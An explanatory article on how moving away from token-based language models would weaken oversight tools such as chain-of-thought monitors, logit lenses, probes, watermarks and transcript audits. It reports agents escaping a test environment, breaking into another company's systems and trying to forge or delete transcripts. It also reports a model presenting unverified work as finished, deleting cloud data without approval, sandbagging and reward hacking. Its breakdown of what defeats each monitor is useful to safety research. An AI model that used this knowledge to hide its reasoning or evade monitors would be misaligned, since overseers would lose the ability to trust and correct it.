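# How moving away from token-based architectures would affect oversight tools

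## What is a token, and in what ways can a model do without it?

A large language model produces text by predicting what comes next, adding its prediction to the text, and predicting again. Most of these models work in tokens rather than letters or whole words. Tokens are text fragments from a fixed list, called the model's vocabulary, that the developer draws up before training.

Many tools for overseeing language models depend on tokens. Some scan the text a model writes while it works on a problem, and others translate the numbers inside the model into entries of its vocabulary. A design that gives tokens a smaller role may weaken both kinds of tool. This became a public worry in September 2026, when The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model so that it could do more of its reasoning without writing anything down. Hashim (2026), in *What's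 neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, described the alarm among safety researchers and OpenAI's reply that people could still monitor Astra's reasoning.

### One sentence through a transformer

Nearly all leading language models use a design called the transformer. It is easiest to explain with an unfinished sentence, such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is".

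A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the sentence into tokens. A token can be a single character or a full word, according to OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?*, and in English it averages about four characters, or three quarters of a word. Most common words have their own entries in the tokenizer's vocabulary, so these eleven words become eleven tokens or slightly more, while a rare surname might be split into several. *The African Language Tax* (2026) lists vocabularies of about 201,000 entries for OpenAI's gpt-oss models and about 262,000 for Google's Gemma 4, and Meta's grew from 128,000 in Llama 3 to roughly 200,000 in Llama 4.

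The model receives each token as a number, its position in the vocabulary. It uses that number to look up a row in the embedding matrix, a table with one row for every vocabulary entry. The row is the token's embedding, a vector (an ordered list of numbers) that is often several thousand numbers long. At this point, the vector for "animal" carries little information beyond which token it is.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, break each layer into two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions, so that the vector at "is" can take in material from "legs" and "webs". Each position can draw only on itself and on positions before it. The feedforward block then works on every position separately. Both blocks add their result to the existing vector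 instead of overwriting it:

new vector = old vector + attention result + feedforward result

The vector at one position after one layer is a hidden state, also called an activation. By the last layer, the hidden state at "is" contains enough information from the rest of the sentence to support a prediction.

To get that prediction out, the model multiplies the last hidden state by the unembedding matrix, a table of weights with one column for every vocabulary entry. The multiplication gives one score per entry. These scores are the logits, and a function called the softmax turns them into probabilities:

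pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of entry i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary had only three entries, "8", "6" and "four", with logits of 5, 3 and 1. The softmax would give about 87 percent to "8", 12 percent to "6" and the rest to "four". In the last step, called sampling, the system draws one token at random according to these probabilities or takes the most probable one. Then it appends the token to the text, looks up its embedding, and runs the stack again for the new position. It continues until it draws a special entry that marks the end.

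In a chain of thought, the model uses this same loop to write text to itself before it answers, and every token it writes becomes input for the next step. Some problems do not need this. Claude Opus 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, can complete "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49 immediately. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that as the model did so, 21, then 42, then 49 became prominent at successively higher layers. But the model has a fixed number of layers, so a long enough calculation will not fit in a single pass through them. If the model writes "21", it can start again at the first layer with 21 as an input and use all its layers for the remaining steps.

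### A channel and a dictionary

The vocabulary does two jobs for an overseer, and the rest of the subject is much easier to follow with the two kept apart.

One job of a token is to carry information from the last layer back to the first, and in a standard transformer nothing else does this. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) show in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* that a token drawn from a vocabulary of |V| entries carries at most log₂|V| bits. For Gemma 4's vocabulary, that is about 18 bits. A hidden state of 4,000 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 64,000 bits. Any information in the top hidden state that does not fit into the choice of one token is not passed back to the first layer.

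The model also keeps a cache of earlier computations that it can use at later positions, so work it doesn't write out is not lost. But Wang and colleagues explain that only the layers above a given layer can use what it produced, and that the top layer's output never enters the cache. A long chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through tokens at some point. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) compares the chain of thought to working memory that the model has to use on hard enough tasks, which gives an overseer something to read. Reading it has been useful in practice, because models that exploit a flaw in their training often say so, in phrases like "Let's hack".

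A narrow channel can still be unreadable, though. Korbak and colleagues concede that a model could in principle use tokens with meanings entirely its own. They expect otherwise because training on human text gives models a strong tendency to use words roughly as people do. But developers can train a model in ways that bypass this tendency. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) discusses a method called abstract chain of thought, which adds new tokens to the vocabulary and trains the model to reason with them, without encouraging any relation to human language. The channel still carries one token at a time, but an overseer learns very little from watching it. Even when a model reasons in ordinary words, its chain of thought can look harmless while the incriminating reasoning stays in the hidden states.

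The vocabulary also helps researchers interpret hidden states, which are long lists of numbers. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges how hard these are to decode. The unembedding matrix turns the last hidden state into scores over the vocabulary. Researchers can also apply it to hidden states from earlier layers to see which tokens score highest, a technique known as the logit lens.

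To get from "the animal that spins webs" to "8" in the sentence about legs, a model has to work out that the animal is a spider, and the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that a refined version of the logit lens found "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the part of the hidden states that pointed to "spider" was replaced with one that pointed to "ant", and the rest was left alone, the model's top answer changed from "8" to "6". So the dictionary entry named something the model was using, and a monitor that read only the text would have had no sign of it.

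The vocabulary has no single entry for a concept that takes several tokens to write. Some methods don't need the vocabulary. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They trained a second network to split the model's internal activity into millions of features, and people labelled those features by looking at the texts that activated them. The researchers found an intermediate step for Texas without using a vocabulary entry, and when they replaced it with California, the model answered "Sacramento". Labelling features is slow, however, whereas every token-based model already has an unembedding matrix.

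A new architecture can damage one of these two jobs and leave the other nearly untouched, because they matter at different times. The channel matters between one pass through the stack and the next, while the dictionary matters within a pass, at any layer a researcher inspects.

### Four departures from tokens

A model can process text as **bytes**, the units in which computers store it, instead of tokens. A byte has 256 possible values, and a plain English letter takes one byte, so "spider" takes six. *Fast Byte Latent Transformer* (Kallini, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reasons for using bytes: token-based models are sensitive to noisy input such as misspellings, have a limited grasp of the characters inside words, and serve some languages worse than others. Byte sequences are longer, however, since a typical token spans several bytes. The Byte Latent Transformer, a design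 from Meta, limits the extra computation by grouping bytes into patches of about four on average and running its largest component once per patch. H-Net, which *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) builds on, also starts from bytes and learns where to place the boundaries between groups.

This change leaves the channel largely intact, because a byte-level model still writes text and still takes that text back as input. But its dictionary shrinks to 256 byte values. The model's output scores rank only those values, so a readout from a hidden state might point to "s" but has no entry for "spider".

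A developer can also keep the vocabulary but pass vectors between steps. In Coconut, another Meta design, the model feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input instead of a token. The full-bandwidth transformer of Wang and colleagues feeds back both the sampled token and the hidden state, so it still writes ordinary text but also carries forward much more information than the text contains. A looped transformer, the design that The Information attributed to Astra, runs its layers several times before it writes each token. In all of these designs, intermediate results can return to lower layers without becoming words. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) offers a way to measure how much computation fits between one readable point and the next.

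These models keep an unembedding matrix, so their vectors can still be mapped to tokens. Experiments are needed to show whether those tokens are a sensible reading of the vectors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow that the logit lens might make Coconut's vectors readable, but they assume in their own calculations that it does not.

**Diffusion.** Ordinary language models write from left to right and cannot change a token once they have written it. A diffusion language model drafts a whole block of text and refines all of it over repeated steps. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from Google DeepMind that starts with a block of random tokens and can change any of them at every step, so later words may influence earlier ones. The model keeps its vocabulary, which still serves as a dictionary, but the channel between steps now carries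 an entire draft instead of one token. Sheffield and colleagues still count such drafts as readable if only tokens pass between steps, though they suspect that reasoning in this form will be harder to follow than a chain of thought.

**Other media.** A model may also produce images, sound or a robot's movements, for which a vocabulary of text fragments has no entries. This matters less when an image is only the final product, which Sheffield and colleagues think is generally the case today. It would matter more if models began to generate images as steps in their reasoning. An overseer might learn a good deal from those images if they still meant what they appeared to mean. Sheffield and colleagues single out a case where they would not, in which a developer trains the model by adjusting the image patches directly for their usefulness to later steps, until the patches no longer correspond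 to what they look like and can carry arbitrary content.

| Departure | What changes | Vocabulary as channel | Vocabulary as dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes | The unit of text | Largely intact; text still passes between steps | Disturbed; 256 entries, none of them a long word |
| Vectors | What passes between steps | Disturbed; hidden states bypass the token or travel beside it | Available, but may not fit the vectors |
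| Diffusion | The order of writing | Altered; a whole draft passes at each step, in some designs with vectors | Largely intact |
| Images, sound, movement | The medium | Disturbed if such output feeds later reasoning | Disturbed; no entries for the new material |

Developers can combine these changes, and some already have. DiffusionGemma is a diffusion model that also passes vectors between steps. Along with each token in the draft, it passes the next step a blend of token embeddings, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each token. Because the blend consists of vocabulary entries, an overseer has a fair chance of describing it with the dictionary, though Engels and colleagues caution that this might not hold for a model with a different design or different training. Kallini and colleagues combine bytes with diffusion in a version of the Byte Latent Transformer that fills in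 a block of several bytes at a time. An overseer of that model has neither word-level entries nor a strict left-to-right order to work with.

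## Which oversight tools read a model through its vocabulary?

Moving away from tokens would affect each oversight tool differently, depending on what the tool uses them for. Some tools need only text that a person could read. Others need the unembedding matrix or the probability of each token. A few need little more than a position at which to look inside the model, and a log of the files an agent deleted doesn't depend on tokens.

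### Tools that read text

A chain-of-thought monitor is usually a second language model. It receives the first model's chain of thought and a question, such as whether that model is cheating on its task, and returns a verdict. A text classifier sorts prompts and answers into allowed and forbidden kinds. In a transcript audit, investigators review the saved record of what a model wrote and did.

None of these tools uses the vocabulary of the model being monitored. The monitor splits the text with its own tokenizer, so the two models could have entirely different vocabularies. The tools need text in a human language that contains the relevant reasoning.

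The investigation of an incident in July 2026 depended heavily on such text. Agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes the evidence, which was about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long, with raw chains of thought. METR had AI models do much of the reading, at a cost of roughly $400,000.

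Henry (2026) recounts in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the agents also researched how to spoof, edit or delete the transcripts. METR judged that they had succeeded in parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale, but it could not rule out better forgeries that it had missed. OpenAI has said that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running.

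Another problem is the number of false alarms. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* covers a study in which AI auditors caught about 98 percent of the reward hacking in agents' logs, where an agent exploited a flaw in how its work was scored. But the auditors also raised about 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, so about three in five alerts were false.

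### How well chain-of-thought monitoring works

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations across 24 environments. In some, the researchers change one thing about the prompt, such as by adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell from the reasoning that the hint affected the result. Others use problems with few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that can be solved only with certain theorems, and the monitor has to work out which steps the model took. The rest concern a property of the result that the researchers can measure separately, such as whether a program passes its tests by cheating.

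The suite's score is g-mean², the square of the geometric mean of two rates:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of bad cases that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of harmless cases that it doesn't flag. A monitor that flags 80 of 100 cheating runs and wrongly flags 10 of 100 honest ones has a g-mean² of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Plain accuracy is misleading when cheating is rare. If one run in a hundred involves cheating, a monitor that never flags anything is 99 percent accurate, but its g-mean² is 0. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) points out that a monitor that flags everything also scores 0.

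Tests with hints need an adjustment, because a model that gives the hinted answer might have reached it without the hint. Suppose it gives that answer in 20 percent of runs without the hint and in 60 percent with it. The hint then accounts for at least 40 of every 60 such answers, or two thirds, but nobody can tell which ones. To get the monitor's true positive rate, the researchers therefore take the share of all such answers that it flags, divide it by two thirds, and cap the result at 1. A monitor that flags half of them gets a rate of 0.75.

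Small samples can distort this calculation. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang et al., 2026) describes a test of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. The score seemed to fall late in a training run because the hint had almost stopped having any effect, and chance errors were counted as sandbagging that the monitor had missed. This made it look as though the model had become better at hiding its reasoning. OpenAI now uses 60 percent of the samples to decide whether a hint has a real effect and computes the score from the rest.

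Guan and colleagues also distinguish monitorability from faithfulness, which would require the text to reflect everything the model computed. An omission harms oversight only when the monitor can't fill it in. If a model doing long multiplication doesn't write that 2 × 2 = 4, for example, no harm is done as long as the monitor can work it out.

The leading models of 2025 did fairly well by this standard. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Stickland, 2026) puts the suite's overall score at roughly 0.7 to 0.8. OpenAI found that longer chains of thought were easier to monitor, and that monitors did far worse when they saw only actions and final answers. It also found a weak spot in Scruples, a test for signs that a model changed a moral judgement to agree with the user.

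In its 2026 system card (safety report) for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI found the model about as easy to monitor, on average, as GPT-5.5. But when the model's tools broke or its coding task was impossible, its chain of thought often treated the fault as temporary or included a plan to disclose it, and the final answer might then present unverified work as finished. A monitor that sees only the chain of thought cannot catch this misreporting.

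In most tests of monitoring, the model is told to hide something or given a reason to. Duzan and Stickland compared this with influences that nobody points out. In one of their four tasks, a user choosing between two options, such as two flights, mentions in passing that an airline has been criticised for its labour practices. In the matched version, the user tells the model to act on the remark and hide that it did. Across seven models and the four tasks, the monitor caught 60 to 94 percent of the changes in behaviour when the instruction was explicit, because the instruction appeared in the model's reasoning. With the casual version, detection fell by 41 to 46 percentage points in two tasks and by 11 in a third. Detection in the two-option task fell from 16 to 5 percent when they added a system prompt of the kind a developer might use to reduce bias, but the remark still influenced the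 answers.

These figures may even overstate how well real monitors would do, since this one knew exactly which remark to look for. On the other hand, it saw only summaries of the three Claude models' reasoning, as any outside monitor of those models would. *Value Leakage* (2026), which studied how a model's own values can bias its answers, found that monitors did much worse still when they saw only the final response.

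In one variation, Duzan and Stickland split the damaging fact into a chain that required the model to connect the airline to a partner company, the partner to a contractor, and the contractor to a fine. Detection in the two-option task rose from 12 to 51 percent. So monitoring improves when the reasoning is too long for the model to do without writing it out. An architecture that can do more reasoning without writing it out would leave fewer such cases.

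In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI expects monitoring to become harder as models grow more capable. The paper tracks two indirect measures. The first is no-CoT capability, which is what a model can do when it must answer without writing a chain of thought. Some architecture changes increase it. The second is how well a model can control its chain of thought on request, such as by avoiding certain words. Models still rarely manage this. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1.3 percent of chains about 5,000 tokens long, compared with 0.4 percent for GPT-5.5.

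### Tools that use the unembedding matrix

The logit lens scores a hidden state h from any layer against each vocabulary entry v:

zᵥ = wᵥ · norm(h)

Here norm is the rescaling the model applies before its final multiplication, and the vector wᵥ holds the unembedding matrix's weights for entry v. The dot means the lens multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results to get the logit zᵥ.

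Suppose a model has only three words in its vocabulary, its hidden states have two numbers each, and we can ignore the rescaling. The model is processing the sentence about the legs of the animal that spins webs.

| Word | Weights | Score for a middle-layer state of (2, 0.5) | Score for a last-layer state of (0.5, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| spider | (2, 0) | 4 | 1 |
| eight | (0, 2) | 1 | 4 |
| web | (1, 1) | 2.5 | 2.5 |

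The softmax turns the middle-layer scores into probabilities of about 79 percent for "spider", 18 percent for "web" and 4 percent for "eight". At the last layer, "eight" and "spider" have changed places. A researcher could conclude that the model identified the animal before working out how many legs it has.

This reading assumes the two numbers mean the same thing at every layer. An early layer might store its evidence for "spider" in the second number instead of the first. Its state would then be (0.5, 2), and the logit lens would wrongly give "eight". Swapping the two numbers before the multiplication would correct the reading.

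The **tuned lens** learns a correction of this kind for each layer. It replaces h with Ah + b, where A is a table of weights and b is a vector. Researchers fit both on a large body of text so that the lens's prediction matches the model's final prediction at that position as closely as possible. This corrects for the change of coordinates, but because the lens is fitted to predict the next token, it favours "eight" over the unspoken "spider" that led to it.

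The **J-lens**, short for Jacobian lens, comes from Anthropic's workspace paper of July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It is the refined lens that found "spider" inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also multiplies the hidden state by a table before applying the unembedding matrix, but the table comes from measuring the model's own sensitivities:

J = average of ∂h(last layer, position t′) / ∂h(this layer, position t)

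Each entry in the table is how much one number in a last-layer state changes when one number in the earlier state changes slightly. The researchers include effects on the same position and all later ones, and average over a thousand prompts. In the toy model, J would be the table that swaps the two numbers. Because of the averaging, a high score for "spider" means that such a state generally makes the model more likely to use the word at some point, even if it doesn't in this conversation.

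The J-lens's readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of a model's layers. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* accepts that the lens finds something significant, whether or not the comparison with a global workspace in the brain is valid.

A J-lens's readout also depends on the language of the text used to fit it. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen et al., 2026) compared lenses fitted to the same model with text in different languages. On Ministral-3-8B, the English and Chinese lenses gave different top tokens for every prompt at one layer, whereas two lenses fitted on the same language differed there for at most 10 percent of prompts. A Chinese word in the readout is therefore poor evidence that the model is "thinking in Chinese". The underlying content was often more stable than the words. When the researchers split the unembedding weights into shared features, the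 same feature dominated the English and Chinese readings for up to 78 percent of prompts at one layer. Their method can also separate the senses of a word such as "bug", which has the same unembedding weights whether it means an insect or a software fault.

Lenses can also be used to check a model's written reasoning. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the logit lens on nine open models to estimate when each had settled on the right answer, defined as the point where that answer's probability passed 0.3. It compared this with when the answer appeared in the text. The two agreed on only 61.9 percent of steps. Of the mismatches, 58 percent were steps where the lens reading had already stopped changing while the model went on writing. Replacing the text of such steps left accuracy almost unchanged. The chain of thought can still be useful to a monitor,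 which may not need to know when the model reached its answer. But without the lens, an overseer would have one less way to find out how much of the text plays no part in reaching the answer.

Direct logit attribution uses the same matrix to measure how much each part of a model contributed to a given prediction. Each block adds its result to the running vector, so the final score for a token is a sum of contributions, provided the researcher holds the rescaling fixed. Suppose the last-layer state (0.5, 2) is the sum of (0.2, 0.1) from the embedding, (0.1, 0.4) from attention and (0.2, 1.5) from a feedforward block. If the weights for "eight" are (0, 2), its score of 4 is the sum of 0.2 from the embedding, 0.8 from attention and 3 from the feedforward block, which contributed the most. The method counts only direct contributions, so it misses any effect a block has on the score through later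 blocks.

An attribution graph, such as the one Lindsey and colleagues built for the "Austin" example, also shows those indirect routes. Most of its nodes are features, but the graph ends at the logit of a specific token. If the output were a patch of an image, a researcher would first have to decide what the graph should explain.

### Tools that use token probabilities

Several tools use the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens, without looking at any hidden state.

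**Entropy** measures how widely the probability is spread:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 87, 12 and 2 percent, the entropy is about 0.6 bits. If all three are equally likely, it is about 1.6 bits. An overseer can use high entropy as a sign that a model is guessing, but entropy measures uncertainty about tokens, not facts. When asked how many legs a spider has, a model may split its probability between "8" and "eight", which raises the entropy even though both answers mean the same thing.

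Perplexity applies a similar idea to a whole text. It is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives the text's tokens, so a text whose tokens each had a probability of 1 in 50 has a perplexity of 50. Some automated attacks append strings of gibberish, which raise a prompt's perplexity, so a perplexity filter rejects prompts that score unusually high. The filter can take its probabilities from a separate model, in which case the main model's architecture makes no difference. The filter will not catch attacks written in fluent English.

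A **watermark** changes a model's token probabilities. In a common design, the system uses a secret key and the preceding token to divide the vocabulary into two halves at every step, then slightly raises the logits of one half. Readers don't notice this, but a detector with the key can count how many tokens came from the favoured half. In a text of 200 tokens, chance would give about 100, so a count of 130 is more than four standard deviations above chance. Thorough paraphrasing removes the signal. The design also assumes a fixed vocabulary and a known preceding token, so a developer would have to adapt it to a model that writes in another order.

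Token probabilities can also help a customer check that a provider is running the model it advertises. The customer or an auditor runs the prompt and the returned text through a trusted copy of that model and looks at the probability of each token. If a cheaper model wrote the answer, the text will contain too many tokens that the advertised model would rarely choose. The check is statistical because numerical differences between machines can shift the probabilities slightly.

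**Resampling** means stopping a model partway through its work and letting it continue several times from the same point. For the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI took unfinished sessions from its staff's use of GPT-5.5 and a near-final version of GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each continued every session, and a monitor graded the results for misbehaviour from 0 to 4. GPT-5.6 Sol took level 3 actions, such as deleting data from cloud storage without approval, more often than GPT-5.5. In a similar exercise with ChatGPT conversations, where OpenAI knew the true rates, the median estimate was off by a factor of 1.5.

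The method works because, in a standard transformer, the tokens so far determine everything the model will compute next, apart from random sampling. A transcript is therefore a complete saved state, and a different model can continue from it. If hidden vectors also passed from step to step, the developer would have to save those too, and another model could not normally use them.

### Tools that need only a position, or no tokens

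A **linear probe** is a simple classifier trained to detect a property from a model's hidden states. It multiplies each number in the state by a learned weight, adds the results, and compares the total with a threshold. Probes rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which *Interpretation Meets Safety* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025) describes as the idea that a concept such as harmfulness corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states. One simple way to find the direction is to subtract the average state for harmless examples from the average for harmful ones. Anthropic trained probes of this type on small, generic datasets to detect when "sleeper agent" models, which behave well until a trigger appears, were about to defect. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reported probes for reward hacking.

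A **sparse autoencoder** finds directions without labelled examples. It is a second network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of features, drawn from a long list of which only a few are active at once:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is a direction the network has learned, each f is the strength of the corresponding feature in the current state, and b is a constant. Training rewards accurate reconstructions that use few features. Researchers can have a language model name each feature based on the passages that activate it.

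Both tools use tokens mainly to mark the positions of hidden states. Bytes, image patches or repeated passes through the layers could also mark positions, although researchers would have to retrain the tools for each new model. The labels of a sparse autoencoder's features depend more on text, since someone has to recognise what the passages that activate a feature have in common. Sparse autoencoders also don't have to read one position at a time. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes early work on sparse autoencoders that average over a whole turn of conversation.

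Action monitoring uses a computer's records of what an agent did, rather than the model's internals. The agent may start an action by writing a command, but the computer records the effect, such as a deleted file or a new network connection. These records look the same whether the agent planned in English or in vectors. However, they appear only after the agent has acted, and they seldom show why it did so.

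### How one developer combines them

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes how the company monitors its own internal use of models. Layer 0 consists of activation probes, which check the model's hidden states at every token it samples and pass on anything suspicious. The layers above are a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. People then decide how to respond.

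The system therefore begins with a tool that uses tokens only as positions. The higher layers probably need readable text. The monitor OpenAI was running earlier in 2026 had access to messages, chains of thought, tool calls and tool outputs, according to the technology news site SecurityBrief New Zealand. If the new reviewer works from the same material, it would lose only the chain of thought when reviewing a model that reasoned in vectors.

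The layers can only partly back each other up. A probe returns a number, which may be enough to raise an alarm but doesn't show what the model was trying to do. The reviewer and the people above it would have to work that out from whatever text remained.

### What each tool depends on

| Tool | What it needs | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought monitor | Readable reasoning | Reasoning in vectors or private codes; influences the model doesn't write down |
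| Text classifier | Readable prompts or answers | Disguised wording; output in another medium |
| Transcript audit | A complete, readable record | Forged or missing entries; too many false alarms |
| Logit lens | Unembedding matrix; similar coordinates across layers | Early layers; vocabularies without useful words |
| Tuned lens, J-lens | Unembedding matrix; text for fitting | The same vocabularies; a poor choice of fitting text |
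| Direct logit attribution, attribution graphs | A token score to explain | Output that no single token represents |
| Entropy, perplexity filters | A probability for each token | Hidden or missing probabilities; fluent attacks, for the filter |
| Resampling | A transcript that fixes the model's state | Vectors carried outside the text |
| Watermark | Control over the choice of each token | Paraphrasing; a different vocabulary or writing order |
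| Check on the served model | A trusted copy that can score each token | No access to such a copy; output it cannot score token by token |
| Linear probe | Hidden states at known positions; labelled examples | A new model, until researchers retrain the probe |
| Sparse autoencoder | Hidden states; passages for labelling | A new model, until researchers retrain it; features that nobody can name |
| Action monitoring | Records of what the agent did | Harm that looks like ordinary work; harm too fast to stop |

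## How much can a model compute between one readable step and the next?

A chain-of-thought monitor reads the tokens a model writes, but not the computation between them. A model that can fit only a few steps of reasoning between tokens has to write down some of a complicated plan, while one that can fit thousands may not have to write down any of it.

### Why long reasoning has to be written down

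Korbak and colleagues base their argument on the one-way flow of information through a transformer, which moves up through the layers and returns to the bottom only as a written token. Suppose a model has 50 layers and a problem takes 200 steps, each of which needs the previous result and uses one layer. The model can complete at most 50 steps in one pass. A longer prompt doesn't help, because it lets the model do more in parallel but doesn't add layers. To reach step 51, the model has to write an intermediate result into a token and start again from the first layer.

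Korbak and colleagues distinguish this necessity from a propensity to think out loud. Models often write down reasoning they could have done without writing, which helps monitors. A model might stop doing this if its developer rewarded short chains of thought, or if it detected that someone was reading them. It would still have to write out its reasoning on tasks that take more sequential steps than its layers can perform.

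How much protection this gives depends on whether the worst things a model could do require long reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think many of them do, especially those involving planning ahead and avoiding detection, such as a model secretly copying its own weights to another computer. They leave the question open, though, because people are starting to trust models with work where a single bad action could do serious damage. Sheffield and colleagues add that developing and revising a strategy has to happen in sequence, and that considering many strategies in parallel can't replace it.

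*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) gives a mathematical version of the argument for transformers whose number of layers and numerical precision stay fixed as problems get larger. Without a chain of thought, these transformers can solve only problems that a circuit of fixed depth could solve, but with T written steps they can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates could. In the paper's experiments, writing out steps greatly improved accuracy on tasks such as repeatedly squaring a number, particularly for models with few layers.

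Theorems of this kind describe what happens as problems grow without limit, so they don't give the point at which a particular model will fail. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, applied a related theorem to three open models from 2024. It guaranteed failure only for prompts so long that the number of tokens in them would have more than 10³⁴ digits. Kurtulush therefore tested the models directly. They solved school-level word problems either in at most 32 tokens, too few for much working, or with a chain of thought of up to 2,048 tokens. The largest model, Qwen-2.5-32B, got these results:

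| Calculation steps in the problem | Correct without a chain of thought | Correct with one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 98% |
| 2–3 | 54% | 95% |
| 4–6 | 18% | 92% |
| 7 or more | 7% | 93% |

The last row covers only 14 problems, but the same model showed a similar decline on harder mathematics. On two multiple-choice tests where most questions require recalling a fact, a chain of thought added at most 4.6 percentage points for any of the three models.

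The experiment supports the argument but doesn't settle it, because a model that writes more also computes more in total. Kurtulush acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of this extra computation from the benefit of storing intermediate results. Memorised answers are an unlikely explanation, since the gap for Qwen-2.5-32B grew from 54 to 60 points when the problems had new names and numbers. The point at which writing becomes necessary also shifts as models improve. Without a chain of thought, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 23 percent of the word problems, and the 32-billion-parameter model solved 40 percent.

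### Turning the argument into a number

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure how much a model can compute between tokens using **circuit depth**, a concept from computational complexity theory. They point out that counting layers would depend too much on judgment, because it isn't clear whether a rescaling step is a separate layer or whether an attention layer should count for more than a simple multiplication by weights.

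A circuit breaks a calculation into simple, connected operations called gates. Here, a gate can combine two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or apply a function to one number. The depth of the circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of only three, because four pairs can be added at the same time, then two pairs, then one. In general, adding n numbers has a depth of log₂ n, rounded up. Depth therefore measures how long a calculation would take if every gate could run as soon as its inputs were ready.

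The same function can be wired in many ways, some of them wasteful, so its depth is that of the best circuit:

Depth(f) = the smallest value, over all circuits that compute f, of the longest path

The circuits must also be reasonably small relative to the network, because otherwise a huge lookup table could replace a long calculation. Finding the shallowest such circuit for a large network is generally intractable, so in practice researchers add up the depth along the longest path through the network as built. The true depth may be lower than this figure but can't be higher.

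Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat all of a language model's runs, one for each token, as one large circuit. They mark certain nodes in the circuit as readable. These always include the original input and the final output, and in an ordinary transformer they also include every token of the chain of thought. **Opaque serial depth** is the length of the longest path from one readable node to the next.

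The worked example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results. Hidden neurons then apply a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Part of the network | Multiply | Add | ReLU | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer (one input) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer (four inputs) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
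| Output (four inputs) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. If an overseer could understand the four numbers leaving the second hidden layer, those would be readable nodes too. The longest opaque path would then run from the input to that layer, and the figure would fall to 6.

For Google's Gemma 3 models, with the longest input each can take, the researchers calculated these upper bounds by hand:

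| Model | Layers | Opaque serial depth, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

In the smallest model, 22 layers attend only to the nearest 512 tokens and contribute 169 levels of computation each. The other four attend to the whole text and contribute 181 each. The embedding lookup, final rescaling and output scores add another 48. Doubling the length of the text would raise the total by only 8, because adding twice as many numbers takes one more level and each of the four whole-text layers does two such sums.

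The depth of 4,490 is a count of additions, multiplications and other tiny operations, about 170 per layer. Nobody knows how many of these make up a useful step of reasoning, so the figure is more informative for comparing models than for counting reasoning steps.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also released a program that does the calculation in seconds rather than hours, though it overestimates their own figures by about 28 percent. They tried it on a mixture-of-experts model, a design that uses only some of its weights for each token. This model had 91 billion parameters, with 11 billion active at a time. The program gave it a depth of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. They conclude that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower than ordinary ones. But this model had 28 layers to Gemma's 48, and they measured it on a much shorter text, so the mixture-of-experts design can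 account for only part of the difference.

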